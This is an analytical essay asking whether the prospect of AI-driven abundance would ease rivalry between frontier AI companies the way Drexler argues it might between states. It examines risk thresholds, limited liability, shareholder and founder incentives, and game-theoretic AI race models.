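# Does the prospect of abundance ease rivalry between AI companies as well as between states?

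## What is the abundance argument, and does it cover companies?

According to the abundance argument, rivals would have less reason to fight if they knew that a new technology was about to multiply the resources available to them many times over. People, companies and governments often compete because resources are limited, so whatever one takes, another has to do without. With far more resources available, each could become much richer than it is today without taking anything from the others, and a secure share would be worth more to each than a risky bid for nearly everything. The technology in question is usually advanced artificial intelligence (AI), meaning computer systems that can do most of the work people now do, including the research that leads to further technology.

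Writers who make the argument mostly have states in mind. But companies build the most capable AI systems, and they compete for customers, investors' money and influence over the technology's direction. Whether abundance would ease their rivalry too depends on parts of the argument that are easy to overlook when the rivals are governments.

The fullest version of the abundance argument comes from Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology. He presented it in a 2018 talk at EA Global, an effective altruism conference, and again in a 2024 article, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*. The title refers to the economist Vilfredo Pareto. Economists call an outcome Pareto-preferred if it leaves at least one party better off and nobody worse off. Drexler uses "Paretotopia" to mean the range of futures in which every party gains a great deal.

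### From a fixed total to a thousandfold one

Drexler begins with two actors, A and B, who each hold 0.5 of a fixed total of 1. If A takes 0.9, B is left with 0.1. Any gain for one is an equal loss for the other, which economists call a zero-sum game.

Drexler then measures what resources are worth to their holder instead of their amount. Each further unit is worth less than the one before, which economists call diminishing returns. A second car, for example, matters less to most people than the first. Drexler represents this with a logarithm, which makes every doubling worth the same. Going from $100,000 to $200,000 counts for as much as going from $100 million to $200 million. On this scale, A gains ln 1.8, or about 0.59, by moving from 0.5 to 0.9, while B loses about 1.61 by falling to 0.1. The grab harms B nearly three times as much as it benefits A. But A still gains, so their interests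 remain opposed.

Next the total grows by half, to 1.5. An equal split now gives each actor 0.75, so for the first time both can gain. But the temptation to grab is still strong. If A took 90 percent of the new total, it would have 1.35, and B would have 0.15, less than a third of what B started with. On a logarithmic scale, A gains 0.41 from a peaceful equal split and 0.99 from the grab.

Finally, the total grows 1,000-fold, so half is now 500. If A takes 90 percent, B still has 100, which is 200 times B's original holding. A's gain in value is 6.91 from a peaceful half and 7.50 from a 90 percent share, so taking the larger share adds less than a tenth to an already very large gain. Even taking everything would add only about 0.69 to the value of half. This is the core of the case Drexler made in London, that on this scale having everything is not very much better than having a reasonable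 share.

Growth has made everyone richer before without ending conflict, which *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* attributes to the growth being too slow to affect anyone's decisions. Drexler puts the world economy's usual growth rate at around 3.5 percent a year. At that pace, a 1.5-fold expansion takes about 12 years and a 1,000-fold one about 200. He expects AI to bring expansion on the 1,000-fold scale within the period that decision-makers plan for.

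### What shrinks is the risk worth running

The difference between 0.99 and 0.41 is 0.59 (allowing for rounding), and so is the difference between 7.50 and 6.91. Under logarithmic value, holding 90 percent is better than holding 50 percent by ln 1.8, whatever the size of the total, so abundance does not narrow the gap.

Drexler concedes this in a footnote. He imagines someone with $100,000 a year to spend, who might stay there or go up to $200,000, and then the same person about to receive either $100 million or $200 million. Under the logarithm, the difference is worth the same in both cases, yet he thinks most people would care far more about the first. He replies that people judge outcomes from their current position, from which the two fortunes look much alike. This is plausible as a description of people, but he cites no evidence for it, and it amounts to giving up the logarithm where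 the argument most depends on it.

Risk gives the argument firmer support. "Greed brings risk", as Drexler said in the talk: an attempt to take nearly everything stirs up opposition that a moderate claim would not, and once one allows for that, he argued, the attempt has a negative payoff. He attached no probabilities to this, but the example is simple enough to supply them. Let the total grow k-fold, let p be the chance that A's bid for 90 percent fails, and suppose that failure puts A back at 0.5. Settling for half gains A ln k for certain. Bidding gains A ln(1.8k) if it works and nothing if it does not. The bid is therefore the better choice only when (1 − p) × ln(1.8k) is greater than ln k, or, rearranged, when

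p < ln 1.8 / ln(1.8k).

| Growth of the total | Gain from a secure half | Gain from 90 percent | The bid pays only if the chance of failure is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.41 | 0.99 | 59% |
| 10-fold | 2.30 | 2.89 | 20% |
| 100-fold | 4.61 | 5.19 | 11% |
| 1,000-fold | 6.91 | 7.50 | 8% |

So the gain from a successful greedy bid stays the same while the loss from a failed one grows, because A now has a fortune to lose. After a 1.5-fold expansion, A should gamble even if failure is slightly more likely than success, but after a 1,000-fold expansion it should gamble only if it is more than 92 percent sure of winning.

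Most of the fall comes early. A tenfold expansion already lowers the limit from 59 percent to 20, so the argument keeps much of its strength even for people who don't expect a thousandfold expansion. But the limit never reaches zero. An actor who is 95 percent sure of winning should still make the bid at 1,000-fold, so Drexler's negative payoff holds only for those with real reason to doubt their chances.

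The result also depends on how quickly each further unit loses value. If it loses value faster than under a logarithm (say each actor values its holdings at minus one divided by their size), the limit at 1,000-fold expansion drops from 8 percent to about 0.04 percent, and Drexler's intuition about the two fortunes holds. If value is linear, so each further unit is worth as much as the last, the limit stays above 44 percent however large the expansion.

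The loser's outcome matters just as much. Drexler mentions global destruction as a possible result of conflict. If a failed bid left A with only a tenth of its original holding, the limits would be tighter, at about 18 percent after a 1.5-fold expansion and 6 percent after a 1,000-fold one. If a failed bid instead left A with 10 percent of the new, larger total, the limit would be about 27 percent at every level of growth, because k cancels out. Abundance therefore makes A more careful only if losing means missing out on the abundance, which is a natural assumption for a state that loses a major war but much less obvious for a company that comes second in a market.

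### The conditions

Drexler attaches several conditions to all this, some in the main text and some in footnotes.

One condition is that the actors see the expansion coming and understand what it implies. At least half of the London talk dealt with this. Drexler argued that in 2018 the prospect lay outside the Overton window, the range of ideas that people in a given circle can discuss without looking foolish. He wanted researchers to prepare scenario plans and draft agreements in advance, some of them through the unofficial contacts that diplomats call "track two". When events gave institutions "a hard shove", each would have a cooperative policy ready and would know that the others had one too.

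A footnote to *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* adds another condition, that the choice is in effect a single step. Drexler says only that a series of small decisions is not the same as one decision about a transformation, but the formula shows how much difference this makes. Ten doublings multiply a total about 1,000-fold. An actor who decides once, about the whole expansion, should bid for 90 percent only if the chance of failure is below 8 percent. For an actor who decides on each doubling separately, and risks only that round's growth, the limit is about 46 percent every time. A company that plans one model or one financial year at a time looks more like the second actor, whatever its executives believe about the long run.

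The argument also requires that the actors not seek power over other people. Drexler is not very worried about status, the wish to be richer than the neighbours, because abundance can make everyone richer without changing the ranking. In the talk he pictured billionaires who build starships and a global poor who have only orbital spacecraft, and he added that he was serious. But he calls the value placed on power "problematic". A thousandfold expansion does not produce a thousand times as much control over others, so a leader who wants control, as some founders of AI companies may, has no reason to settle.

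The last condition is that one actor's wealth must not threaten another's safety. Otherwise each will need to keep up with the other, however rich both become. In this trap, usually called the security dilemma, weapons that one side builds for defence look aggressive to the other, and an arms race follows. Drexler believes that advanced technology could support defences good enough to make unequal resources safe. He sets the question aside as too large and says it needs further investigation, so a good deal of the argument rests on a claim the article does not establish.

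### Where companies come in

On its face, the argument covers companies. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* lists the competing actors as "individuals, corporations, or nation-states", and its algebra is the same whichever of these A and B are.

The argument does not return to corporations after that one mention. The article opens with conflict among tribes and states, and a footnote there traces war back to fights over land. The footnote about the $100,000 income concerns a single person. In the talk, Drexler spoke of the South China Sea, the US military, the Communist Party of China and billionaires. His follow-up essay *Coercive Cooperation* (2025) starts from the choices facing great powers, and posts in his newsletter *AI Prospects* up to June 2025 include pieces on national strategy and the folly of an AI arms race. Neither the talk nor the article works through a case of two firms competing.

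The nearest he comes is in another footnote, where he mentions market share, along with attention, as something one might count as a resource, while admitting that a resource-based model captures only one side of a complicated reality. Market share doesn't suit his argument, because shares add up to 100 percent however much the market grows. Two companies that care only about share are therefore always in the first step of the example, where the total is fixed. They gain nothing by staying put, and if they also lose nothing by failing, any chance of success justifies a bid. The argument applies to companies only if they care about something that can grow, such as revenue, profit or what their owners can do with the money.

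The main frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general AI models, are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and held an interest worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Microsoft is one of OpenAI's largest shareholders (IBTimes Australia, *Microsoft Shares Slide 3%*, 2026), and the Japanese investment group SoftBank has about 13 percent, according to Observer's *How SoftBank Group Chairman and CEO Masayoshi Son Paid* (2026). In February 2026 OpenAI announced a $50 billion investment from Amazon (OpenAI, *Scaling AI for everyone*, 2026). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed on the Nasdaq stock exchange on November 19, 2026. Amazon then held 14.6 percent of it and Google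 13.4 percent, all in non-voting shares (Lichtenberg, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*, 2026). The seven co-founders' holding entity has 50.1 percent of the votes, and a trust can appoint a majority of the board, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026). Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Meta trains its models in-house. xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, has belonged to the rocket company SpaceX since February 2026 (SlashGear, *4 Tech Brands Owned By SpaceX*, 2026). Elon Musk holds about 85 percent of SpaceX's votes, based on figures in IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Could Gain 56% Voting Control in $3.5T SpaceX-Tesla Merger* (2026).

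Drexler's actor A has a single stock of resources and a single way of valuing it, which is true of few of these companies. A nonprofit foundation, a group of founders and a Japanese investment group can all have a claim on the same company's profits, or a say in how it pursues them, and each may value a thousandfold expansion differently. Applying the formula to a company therefore requires deciding whose diminishing returns to count.

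## What does a company stand to lose, compared with a state?

Economists usually assume that a company is risk-neutral, meaning that it cares about the average result of a gamble, not how widely the possible results vary. This treats each extra dollar as worth the same to the company, however much it already has, and ignores anyone's diminishing returns. Trout (2025) relies on this assumption in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, a study of insurance for AI companies, calling firms "typically risk-neutral".

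### Why shareholders want a company to gamble

The assumption makes sense because most shareholders spread their money across many companies. Suppose an investor has $1 million, of which $1,000 is in one company, and that company takes a gamble with even chances of gaining or losing half its value. The investor then gains or loses $500. Under the logarithm that Drexler uses, that risk is as bad as losing about 13 cents for certain. If the whole $1 million were in the company, the risk would be as bad as losing about $134,000. An investor with small stakes in many companies can therefore let each of them take any gamble that makes money on average, as long as they don't all fail together.

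Linear value changes Drexler's example a great deal. When the total grows k-fold, settling for half gains A 0.5k − 0.5, and a successful bid for 90 percent gains it 0.9k − 0.5. With p again the chance of failure, the bid is the better choice when

p < 0.4k / (0.9k − 0.5).

| Growth of the total | Logarithmic value: bid if the chance of failure is below | Linear value: bid if the chance of failure is below |
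|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 59% | 71% |
| 10-fold | 20% | 47% |
| 100-fold | 11% | 45% |
| 1,000-fold | 8% | 44% |

Abundance makes a linear actor slightly more careful at first, but further abundance changes its behavior very little. A successful bid brings 80 percent more than a secure half, and a linear actor wants that extra 80 percent just as much when it is already rich. At 1,000-fold abundance, it should bid even if it is only slightly more likely to win than to lose.

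Bankruptcy hardly deters such an actor either. If a failed bid also wiped out A's original holding, the limit at 1,000-fold would still be 44 percent, because that holding is tiny compared with the prize. Under logarithmic utility, by contrast, losing everything is infinitely bad, so only certain success would justify the bid.

But diversification makes investors value money linearly only while their stake in the company stays small, and a thousandfold expansion might not leave it small. Suppose the investor with $1,000 in the company and $999,000 elsewhere sees no change in the rest of the portfolio. If the company settles for half of a 1,000-fold expansion, the $1,000 becomes $1 million and makes up half of the investor's wealth. This investor would want the company to bid only if the chance of failure were below about 33 percent. The investor is then more cautious than a linear actor,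 but the limit is still four times that of someone with everything at stake. If AI also made the other investments ten times as valuable whoever won, the limit would rise to about 42 percent. So abundance that reaches shareholders through the rest of their portfolios makes them more willing to let one company gamble.

### Who pays when the gamble fails

Under limited liability, shareholders can normally lose no more than they invested. If a company owes more than it owns, its creditors bear the difference.

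A gamble that lowers a company's total value can still benefit its shareholders, whom the directors serve. *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (Laster, 2024), a Delaware judge's ruling in a lawsuit against Meta's directors, describes a company worth $100 that owes $70, which leaves $30 for its shareholders. Suppose this company takes a gamble with even chances of ending up worth $160 or $20. The average outcome is $90, so the gamble loses $10 on average. But the shareholders get either $90 or nothing, an average of $45, up from $30. The creditors get either $70 or $20, so their average falls from $70 to $45.

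Under Delaware law, as Laster explained, directors must keep working for the shareholders' benefit even when the company is close to insolvency. Lenders know this and protect themselves with higher interest rates and contract terms. Anthropic is an example of how much lenders and suppliers can have at stake. In October 2026 it filed an S-1, the document a US company submits before selling shares to the public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion and its funds on hand at $131 billion. Most of its revenue depends on how much customers use its models, while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, the company warned in the filing that slower growth could therefore lead to defaults.

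People harmed by an accident are in a worse position than lenders because they never agreed to any terms. Suppose a failed bid in the 1,000-fold example also did damage equal to the whole expanded total. An actor that had to pay for the damage should bid only if the chance of failure were below 21 percent, but a company that can lose only what it has would still use the 44 percent limit.

The larger a company is, the more of the damage it could pay for. Trout considered whether the companies could pay a bill of $20 billion, about the most that commercial insurers cover for one company. In mid-2025 Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could all have paid it easily, but he doubted that the start-ups could. Anthropic has since grown enough that its ability to pay is no longer in doubt. But a major disaster could cost far more than $20 billion, and existing policies exclude war-like acts and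 failures of critical infrastructure, so Trout concluded that the economy is largely uninsured against AI catastrophes. His employer is in the AI insurance business and has an interest in that conclusion. Anthropic, which has no such interest, conceded in the filing that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

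Limited liability has its defenders. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on AI agents, compares it to a subsidy for starting businesses and notes that courts can still hold owners responsible in some cases. Some of the harm from an accident can also fall on the industry. Anthropic warned investors that a serious accident at any frontier company could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation on all of them, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. This gives each company a reason to want its rivals to be careful, but a weaker reason to be careful itself, because it bears the full burden of its own caution while sharing the benefit with them.

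Diversified shareholders have a reason to object to all this, because the damage would fall partly on their other investments. James McRitchie, a Meta shareholder, made roughly this argument in the Delaware case, claiming that Meta's directors had harmed shareholders' wider portfolios by raising Meta's profits at the expense of the economy. Laster dismissed the claim, holding that directors serve shareholders as investors in that one company, and not as investors in everything else, or as employees, customers or members of a community. Directors can therefore act on their shareholders' tolerance for risk while ignoring those shareholders' stake in the rest of the economy.

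A company can commit in its founding documents to more than shareholders' returns. Anthropic, for example, is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must also weigh a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) commits its directors to balancing shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the responsible development of AI. Because they must balance all three, directors can turn down a gamble that endangers outsiders, but they also have plenty of room to accept one.

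### What defeat means for a state

A state is responsible for the welfare of its citizens, most of whom have their homes, jobs and families in one country. They cannot spread their risk across many countries as an investor can across many companies. A state can default on its debts, but no court can wind it up and move its citizens to a better-run state.

That is roughly what happens to the staff of a failed company. Trout points out that California, where much of the industry's workforce is employed, does not enforce the contract clauses that stop employees from joining a rival. The researchers would find new jobs, and new owners would take over the data centres. Investors would lose their money, but nearly everything that made the company productive would survive the failure. A country that loses a major war may lose its people and buildings too. If defeat means destruction, the logarithmic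 actor should settle for half at any level of growth, even without the prospect of abundance.

The same stakes can also make states race. The online essay Keep the Future Human describes military and intelligence leaders who fear that the first country to develop highly capable AI could gain an insurmountable advantage. A leader with that fear may have no wish for 90 percent of the gains but still refuse to slow down, doubting that their country would actually get half.

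If there is no war, a state that comes second in AI is much better off than a company that does. Most countries have never built an airliner, but their citizens still fly cheaply. Similarly, people in a country with no leading AI company could buy medicines, software and machines that a foreign AI had made cheap.

Cheap AI does not help a company that comes second as it might help a state, because the company has to match the lower prices that benefit its customers. If one rival takes the whole market, the runner-up may be left with only its debts. That has not happened so far. OpenAI and Anthropic are "neck-and-neck competitors", according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), and in October 2026 OpenAI told investors that its annualised revenue had reached $50 billion, according to a source cited in The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD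 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). Whichever of them is second therefore has high revenue, though not necessarily a profit, and OpenAI has been cutting the prices of its cheaper models.

How comfortable it is to come second depends on access to the leading AI and on who receives the income from it. Governments can restrict access, as the US Commerce Department did when it placed export restrictions on two of Anthropic's models, which it lifted only in late June 2026, according to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, a Greek news report. On income, *Keep the Future Human* argues that companies are attracted to general AI by the chance to replace workers outright. If a foreign company's AI did the work and the company's owners kept the earnings, people in other countries might see their wages fall more than prices.

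Cheaper goods for the loser ease the fear of falling behind, but they also reduce the penalty for a failed bid for dominance. In Drexler's example, the limit on acceptable risk rises from 8 percent to about 27 percent if the loser keeps a tenth of the expanded total.

### The people who run and own the companies

The people who make a company's decisions, unlike its diversified shareholders, usually have most of their wealth in it. At Anthropic, chief executive Dario Amodei and his six co-founders together hold about 10 percent of the company, worth roughly $150 billion at the price of its initial public offering (IPO). The Paypers adds that the listing was expected to create thousands of millionaires, on paper, among current and former employees. For someone in that position, gambling with the company is like the gamble facing the investor with the whole $1 million in a single firm. If they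 want the money for themselves and their families, the 8 percent limit describes them better than the 44 percent one.

This is a good reason to expect founders to be more willing to settle than their shareholders, but it is harder to tell how much more willing. WGCU reported that Anthropic's founders sold more than 23 million shares in the offering, which at $83 each comes to about $2 billion, or a little over 1 percent of their holding. People who were very worried about having one big stake would want to sell more than that. But founders who sell heavily at a listing alarm buyers, so Anthropic's founders may have kept the sale small to avoid that, even if they were worried.

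Concentrated wealth can also work against the public. McRitchie argued that Meta's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, was the problem because his fortune depended on one company. At the time of the complaint, his shares were worth about $67.6 billion, and he had majority control with 13.6 percent of the equity. This is compatible with the point about diminishing returns, since an owner whose whole fortune is in one company has a strong reason to avoid gambles that could bankrupt it but little financial reason to avoid harming everyone else.

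Shareholders may care about everyone else even if their investments give them no reason to. In 1970, the economist Milton Friedman argued that executives should generally make as much money as possible for the owners within the rules of society, and that shareholders who want to do good can give their dividends away. In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, Hart and Zingales (2017) agreed that this works if a company's profits can be separated from the harm it does, but pointed out that often they can't be. Someone who would spend $100 of their own money to prevent $120 of harm from pollution should want a company they own to do the same, because a donation may not be able to undo the pollution as cheaply.

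In their model, a company chooses between a clean action and a dirty one that earns more but does damage d to outsiders. Each shareholder gives that damage a weight λ (lambda) between 0, for someone who ignores it, and 1, for someone who counts it in full. A shareholder votes for the clean action if

clean profit > dirty profit − λd.

If the dirty action earns $100, the clean one earns $80 and the damage is $50, then anyone who gives the damage a weight above 0.4 votes for the clean one. The same weight can be applied to the 1,000-fold example in which a failed bid does damage as large as the whole total. A linear actor that ignores the damage bids if the chance of failure is below 44 percent. That threshold falls to 29 percent with a weight of one half and to 21 percent with full weight. The argument fits frontier AI companies better than it fits most others, because an AI catastrophe is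 an extreme case of harm that no donation could reverse.

The model leaves out the harm that shareholders would suffer themselves, which gives small shareholders, but not large ones, almost the same interests as citizens. A billionth of Anthropic is worth about $1,500 at its IPO valuation. If the damage from an accident falls equally on 8 billion people, an entirely selfish person with that stake gains from an extra dollar of company profit only if it does less than $8 of damage to the world. For someone who owns 1 percent of the company, the figure is $80 million.

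But small shareholders rarely decide anything at these companies, so in practice the founders' weight is the one that counts. Hart and Zingales assumed that people feel responsible for harm only when their vote matters, and are otherwise comfortable holding shares in dirty companies. Zuckerberg can outvote all the other shareholders at Meta, and Anthropic's founders hold their majority of its votes through a share with no economic rights. When Meta shareholders made four proposals in 2022 about harms of this kind, the board opposed all of them.

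### Can a government afford to gamble?

Some economists would object that governments can be as risk-neutral as shareholders. Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind argued in 1970 that when the public bears a project's risks, "the government should ignore uncertainty in evaluating public investments" (quoted in Gardner 1979, *The Arrow-Lind Theorem in a Continuum Economy*). They reasoned that a government spreads the gain or loss among so many people that each share is too small to notice.

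If a project has even chances of making or losing $10 billion, and 100 million people share the result equally, each stands to gain or lose $100. For someone with $50,000 and logarithmic utility, bearing that risk is as bad as losing 10 cents for certain. That comes to $10 million for the whole country, a thousandth of the amount at stake. With twice as many people, the total would be $5 million. A government deciding whether to subsidise data centres could therefore reasonably look only at the average result, much as a diversified shareholder would.

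This reasoning depends on conditions that a struggle for dominance doesn't meet. *A note on the arrow-lind theorem*, a later comment, lists them. One is that each person's share of the result shrinks towards zero as the population grows. A financial loss can be divided like this, but an occupation can't, since each of the 100 million people lives under all of it. Another is that the project's result is unrelated to people's other income, which could hardly be true of a technology that transformed the whole economy. So a government may be risk-neutral about its AI budget and still have good reason to be cautious about a bid for supremacy.

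### Rivals without armies

Competing companies in the same country have one clear advantage over states, which is that police and courts protect them from each other. They therefore already meet Drexler's condition that one actor's wealth must not threaten another's safety. Anthropic needs no army to protect itself from Google, however rich Google becomes, and companies can put a promise to share gains in a contract that a court will enforce.

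AI companies fear being left behind commercially. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as claiming that the company will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. A company that believes this has a reason to race much like a state's. But if it loses, its founders and staff keep their lives, their citizenship and any money they made from shares they had already sold.

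## Does a larger prize make companies race less, or harder?

Besides deciding whether to gamble, a company has to decide how much to spend on winning. AI companies compete by buying computing power, hiring researchers and releasing models sooner than they otherwise would, and they get none of this back if they lose. Economists model such rivalry as a contest in which each side puts in effort to raise its chance of winning a prize. How hard each side tries depends mainly on the prize gap, the difference between what the winner and the loser receive. A larger total prize can widen this gap, narrow it or leave it unchanged, so it has no single effect on how hard companies race.

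### What sets the effort in a contest

The simplest contest carries the name of the economist Gordon Tullock. Two companies spend x and y, and the first wins with probability x / (x + y), so a company that spends twice as much as its rival wins two times in three. The winner receives W and the loser L. The first company's expected payoff is

L + (W − L) × x / (x + y) − x.

The company gets at least L whatever happens, so it is really competing for W − L. It should keep spending until one more dollar adds exactly a dollar to its expected winnings, which happens when (W − L) × y / (x + y)² = 1. The rival faces the same sum, so both spend the same amount. Setting y equal to x gives

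x = (W − L) / 4.

If the prize is 100 and the winner takes all of it, each company spends 25. Together they spend half the prize, and each has the same even chance of winning as if neither had spent anything. If the prize is 1,000, each spends 250. But if the winner gets 600 of the 1,000 and the loser 400, each spends only 50. With a split of 550 to 450, each would spend 25, the same as in the first case, although the total prize is ten times as large.

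More rivals make the race more wasteful. Suppose five companies compete for 100 and the four losers get nothing. Each spends 16, compared with 25 if there were only two companies, but total spending rises from 50 to 80. Companies also spend less when outspending a rival brings less of an advantage. If each company's chance of winning depended on the square root of its spending, two companies competing for 100 would spend 12.5 each instead of 25.

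These calculations assume that value is linear, as it would be for a diversified shareholder. Suppose instead that the winner takes 80 percent of the total and the loser 20 percent, that both value their holdings on Drexler's logarithmic scale, and that their effort is subtracted in the same units of value. The gap between winning and losing is ln 4, about 1.39, because the winner has four times as much as the loser whatever the total is. Each then puts in effort worth ln 4 / 4, or about 0.35, whether they are competing over a million dollars or a trillion. If the value of additional holdings falls off faster than under a logarithm, as when each actor values its holdings at minus one divided by their size, the gap shrinks as the total grows.

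| Total, split 80 to 20 | Effort under linear value | Effort under logarithmic value | Effort if value falls off faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15 | 0.35 | 0.0094 |
| 1,000 | 150 | 0.35 | 0.00094 |
| 100,000 | 15,000 | 0.35 | 0.0000094 |

Each column has its own units, so the numbers can be compared only within a column. A larger total makes actors with linear utility race harder, does not change how hard those with logarithmic utility race, and makes actors race less only if their returns diminish faster than logarithmically.

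Even the last column depends on what the racers give up to compete. Some sacrifices, such as the years a founder gives to the company, stay the same however rich people become. If racing mainly requires sacrifices like these, people with steep diminishing returns will race less for a larger fortune. But AI companies fund much of their computing power by selling shares or borrowing, so they are spending part of the fortune they hope to win. As that fortune grows, the value of money to them falls as fast as the value of winning, and they will spend the same fraction of the total however large it is.

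This result is less favourable to the abundance argument than Drexler's example because the loser here shares in the growth.

### Races against the clock

A contest like this leaves out timing, but companies developing AI care about when they succeed as well as whether they are first. Economists have studied timing in models of patent races, in which companies invest in research and the first to make the discovery collects the prize. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, credit early versions to Loury in 1979 and to Lee and Wilde in 1980, who related market structure to the speed of research through a single investment choice.

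A simple race of this kind shows what the prize gap does. Two companies each choose a speed h, which is their chance of making the discovery in any given month. Going twice as fast costs four times as much, so the monthly cost is k × h² / 2, where k is a constant. If the companies care about later profits as much as earlier ones, each chooses

h = 2(W − L) / 3k.

Two companies that would split 1,000 as 600 to 400 therefore move at a fifth of the speed of two competing for all of it.

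Impatience changes the result somewhat. Companies that would rather have money sooner will invest to bring the discovery forward even if the loser gets as much as the winner, and they'll invest more if the discovery is worth more. So a larger prize can speed up research without any rivalry. Abundance would slow the companies down only if it narrowed the gap between the winner's and loser's payoffs enough to outweigh this effect.

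### When racing endangers the prize

The best-known model of an AI race, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, assumes that a team that rushes may cause a disaster that destroys everything for everyone. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes the model, each team has a capability, which is how quickly it could build transformative AI if it took no precautions. Precautions slow it down, so its score in the race is its capability minus its level of safety. The team with the highest score wins, and its level of safety determines the chance of avoiding disaster.

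The model also includes enmity, a measure of hostility between the teams. At an enmity of 0, a team values its rival's victory as much as its own, and at 1, it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose both teams know that the leader has a head start of Δ. The leader chooses a level of safety s, between 0 and 1. To overtake, the follower has to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, and it then wins an AI that turns out well with probability s − Δ. If it stays behind, it gets the leader's safer AI, worth (1 − e) × s to it, where e is enmity. The follower stays behind when (1 − e) × s is at least s − Δ, which means when

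s ≤ Δ / e.

The leader can therefore maintain a safety level of Δ / e, its head start divided by enmity. If its head start is 0.1 and enmity is 1, its safety level can be at most 0.1, and the chance of disaster is 90 percent. If enmity is 0.2, the chance of disaster is 50 percent, and if enmity is 0.1 or below, the leader can be completely safe.

The size of the prize cancels out in this model. If AI is worth a thousand times as much, overtaking a rival and staying behind both become a thousand times as valuable, so the comparison between them doesn't change. Enmity still matters, because it is the gap between winning and losing as a fraction of what the winner gets. Companies that expect a thousandfold expansion are therefore as reckless as companies that don't, unless abundance also makes them care less about which of them wins.

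Adding teams makes the race more dangerous because it tends to narrow the gap between the top two. If capabilities are spread evenly at random between 0 and 1, the average gap is a third with two teams and a sixth with five. With an enmity of 1, going from two teams to five raises the average chance of disaster from 67 percent to 83 percent.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that knowing more about one another can also make competing teams less careful. Two teams that know they are level have no lead to give up for safety, so they take no precautions. A strong team that doesn't know its rival's strength can assume it is probably ahead and keep some precautions.

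A company has no reason to deploy later than its rival just because a disaster would hit it too, according to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025). It would face the same risk whichever of them deployed first, so the risk cancels out when it compares the two options. This assumes that the danger is about the same whoever deploys. A company that thinks its rival's AI is safer than its own has a reason to wait, but few companies are likely to think so.

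### Getting rich enough to stop

If a disaster would kill the competitors as well as take their money, abundance may make them race less after all. Currie (2026), in *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races*, a student draft, combines Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model with one in which AI makes people richer but might kill them. Everyone has logarithmic utility, and two teams decide how much to use AI. Each unit of use adds 10 percent to growth and 1 percent to the risk of extinction, and the loser has less to spend than the winner.

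On a logarithmic scale, the gap between winning and losing stays the same however rich the teams become, but a richer person has more to lose by dying. Currie measures this by how many years' spending people would give up for one more year of life, about six in the United States today. The number rises with wealth, and racing stops once it is high enough. If the loser can spend 30 percent less than the winner, the gap is 0.36. If the follower is 1.8 units behind, overtaking adds about 1.8 percentage points to the risk of extinction. The follower gives up once a year of life is worth 0.36 / 0.018, or about 20 years' spending.

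So abundance does end the race in this model, but very late. To get from 6 to 20, people have to become about a million times richer, and the chance of survival falls to about 25 percent along the way. Someone choosing for everyone, with no rival to beat, would stop when people were 55 times richer and the chance of survival was still 67 percent. With a head start twice as large, at 3.6 units, the leader could also stop there without the follower trying to overtake.

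The result depends heavily on the loser's share. If the loser could spend only a tenth as much as the winner, the follower wouldn't give up until a year of life was worth about 129 years' spending, and hardly anyone would survive that long. An actor that cared only about money and valued every extra dollar equally would never give up, even if the loser could spend 70 percent as much as the winner. Overtaking would succeed without disaster 98.2 percent of the time, so trying would yield an average of 98.2 percent of the winner's spending, which is more than the loser's 70 percent at any level of wealth.

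Currie's teams have lives to lose, which makes the model a better description of founders than of diversified shareholders.

### Racing at an expected loss

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) explain how companies can end up racing for something they expect to make them worse off. The prize is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each company divides scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed raises its chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the risk of what they call doom but delays AGI.

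Adding companies makes this trade-off worse. If more companies share the industry's fixed pool of resources, they put more of it into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in doom. In the simple contest, extra rivals led to wasted spending, but here they lead companies to shift resources from safety to speed.

In the model, companies gain on average from achieving AGI when the market is below a critical size. Above that size, they would prefer that nobody achieved AGI, but they still race.

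Suppose three equally strong companies are racing for an AI worth 90 to the winner, with an even chance of a disaster in which each company would lose 100, whether or not it had dropped out. A company that races has an expected gain of 15 (a third of half of 90) and an expected loss of 50, so it is 35 worse off. If it drops out while the others continue, it is 50 worse off. All three would be better off if none of them raced, but each does better by staying in. In an account from the school where Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda work, Dziuda gives the same reason, that a catastrophe would affect companies "whether they're in the market or not", so they may as well try to win (UChicago Harris, 2026).

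Whether a company should drop out depends on how much safer the world becomes when it does. If dropping out reduced the chance of disaster from 50 percent to 30, the company would lose 30 instead of 35, and it should leave. A small company whose exit would not reduce the risk has the strongest reason to stay. That might partly explain why AI executives warn about their own products and keep building them, although people who expected to run a safer company than their rivals would do the same.

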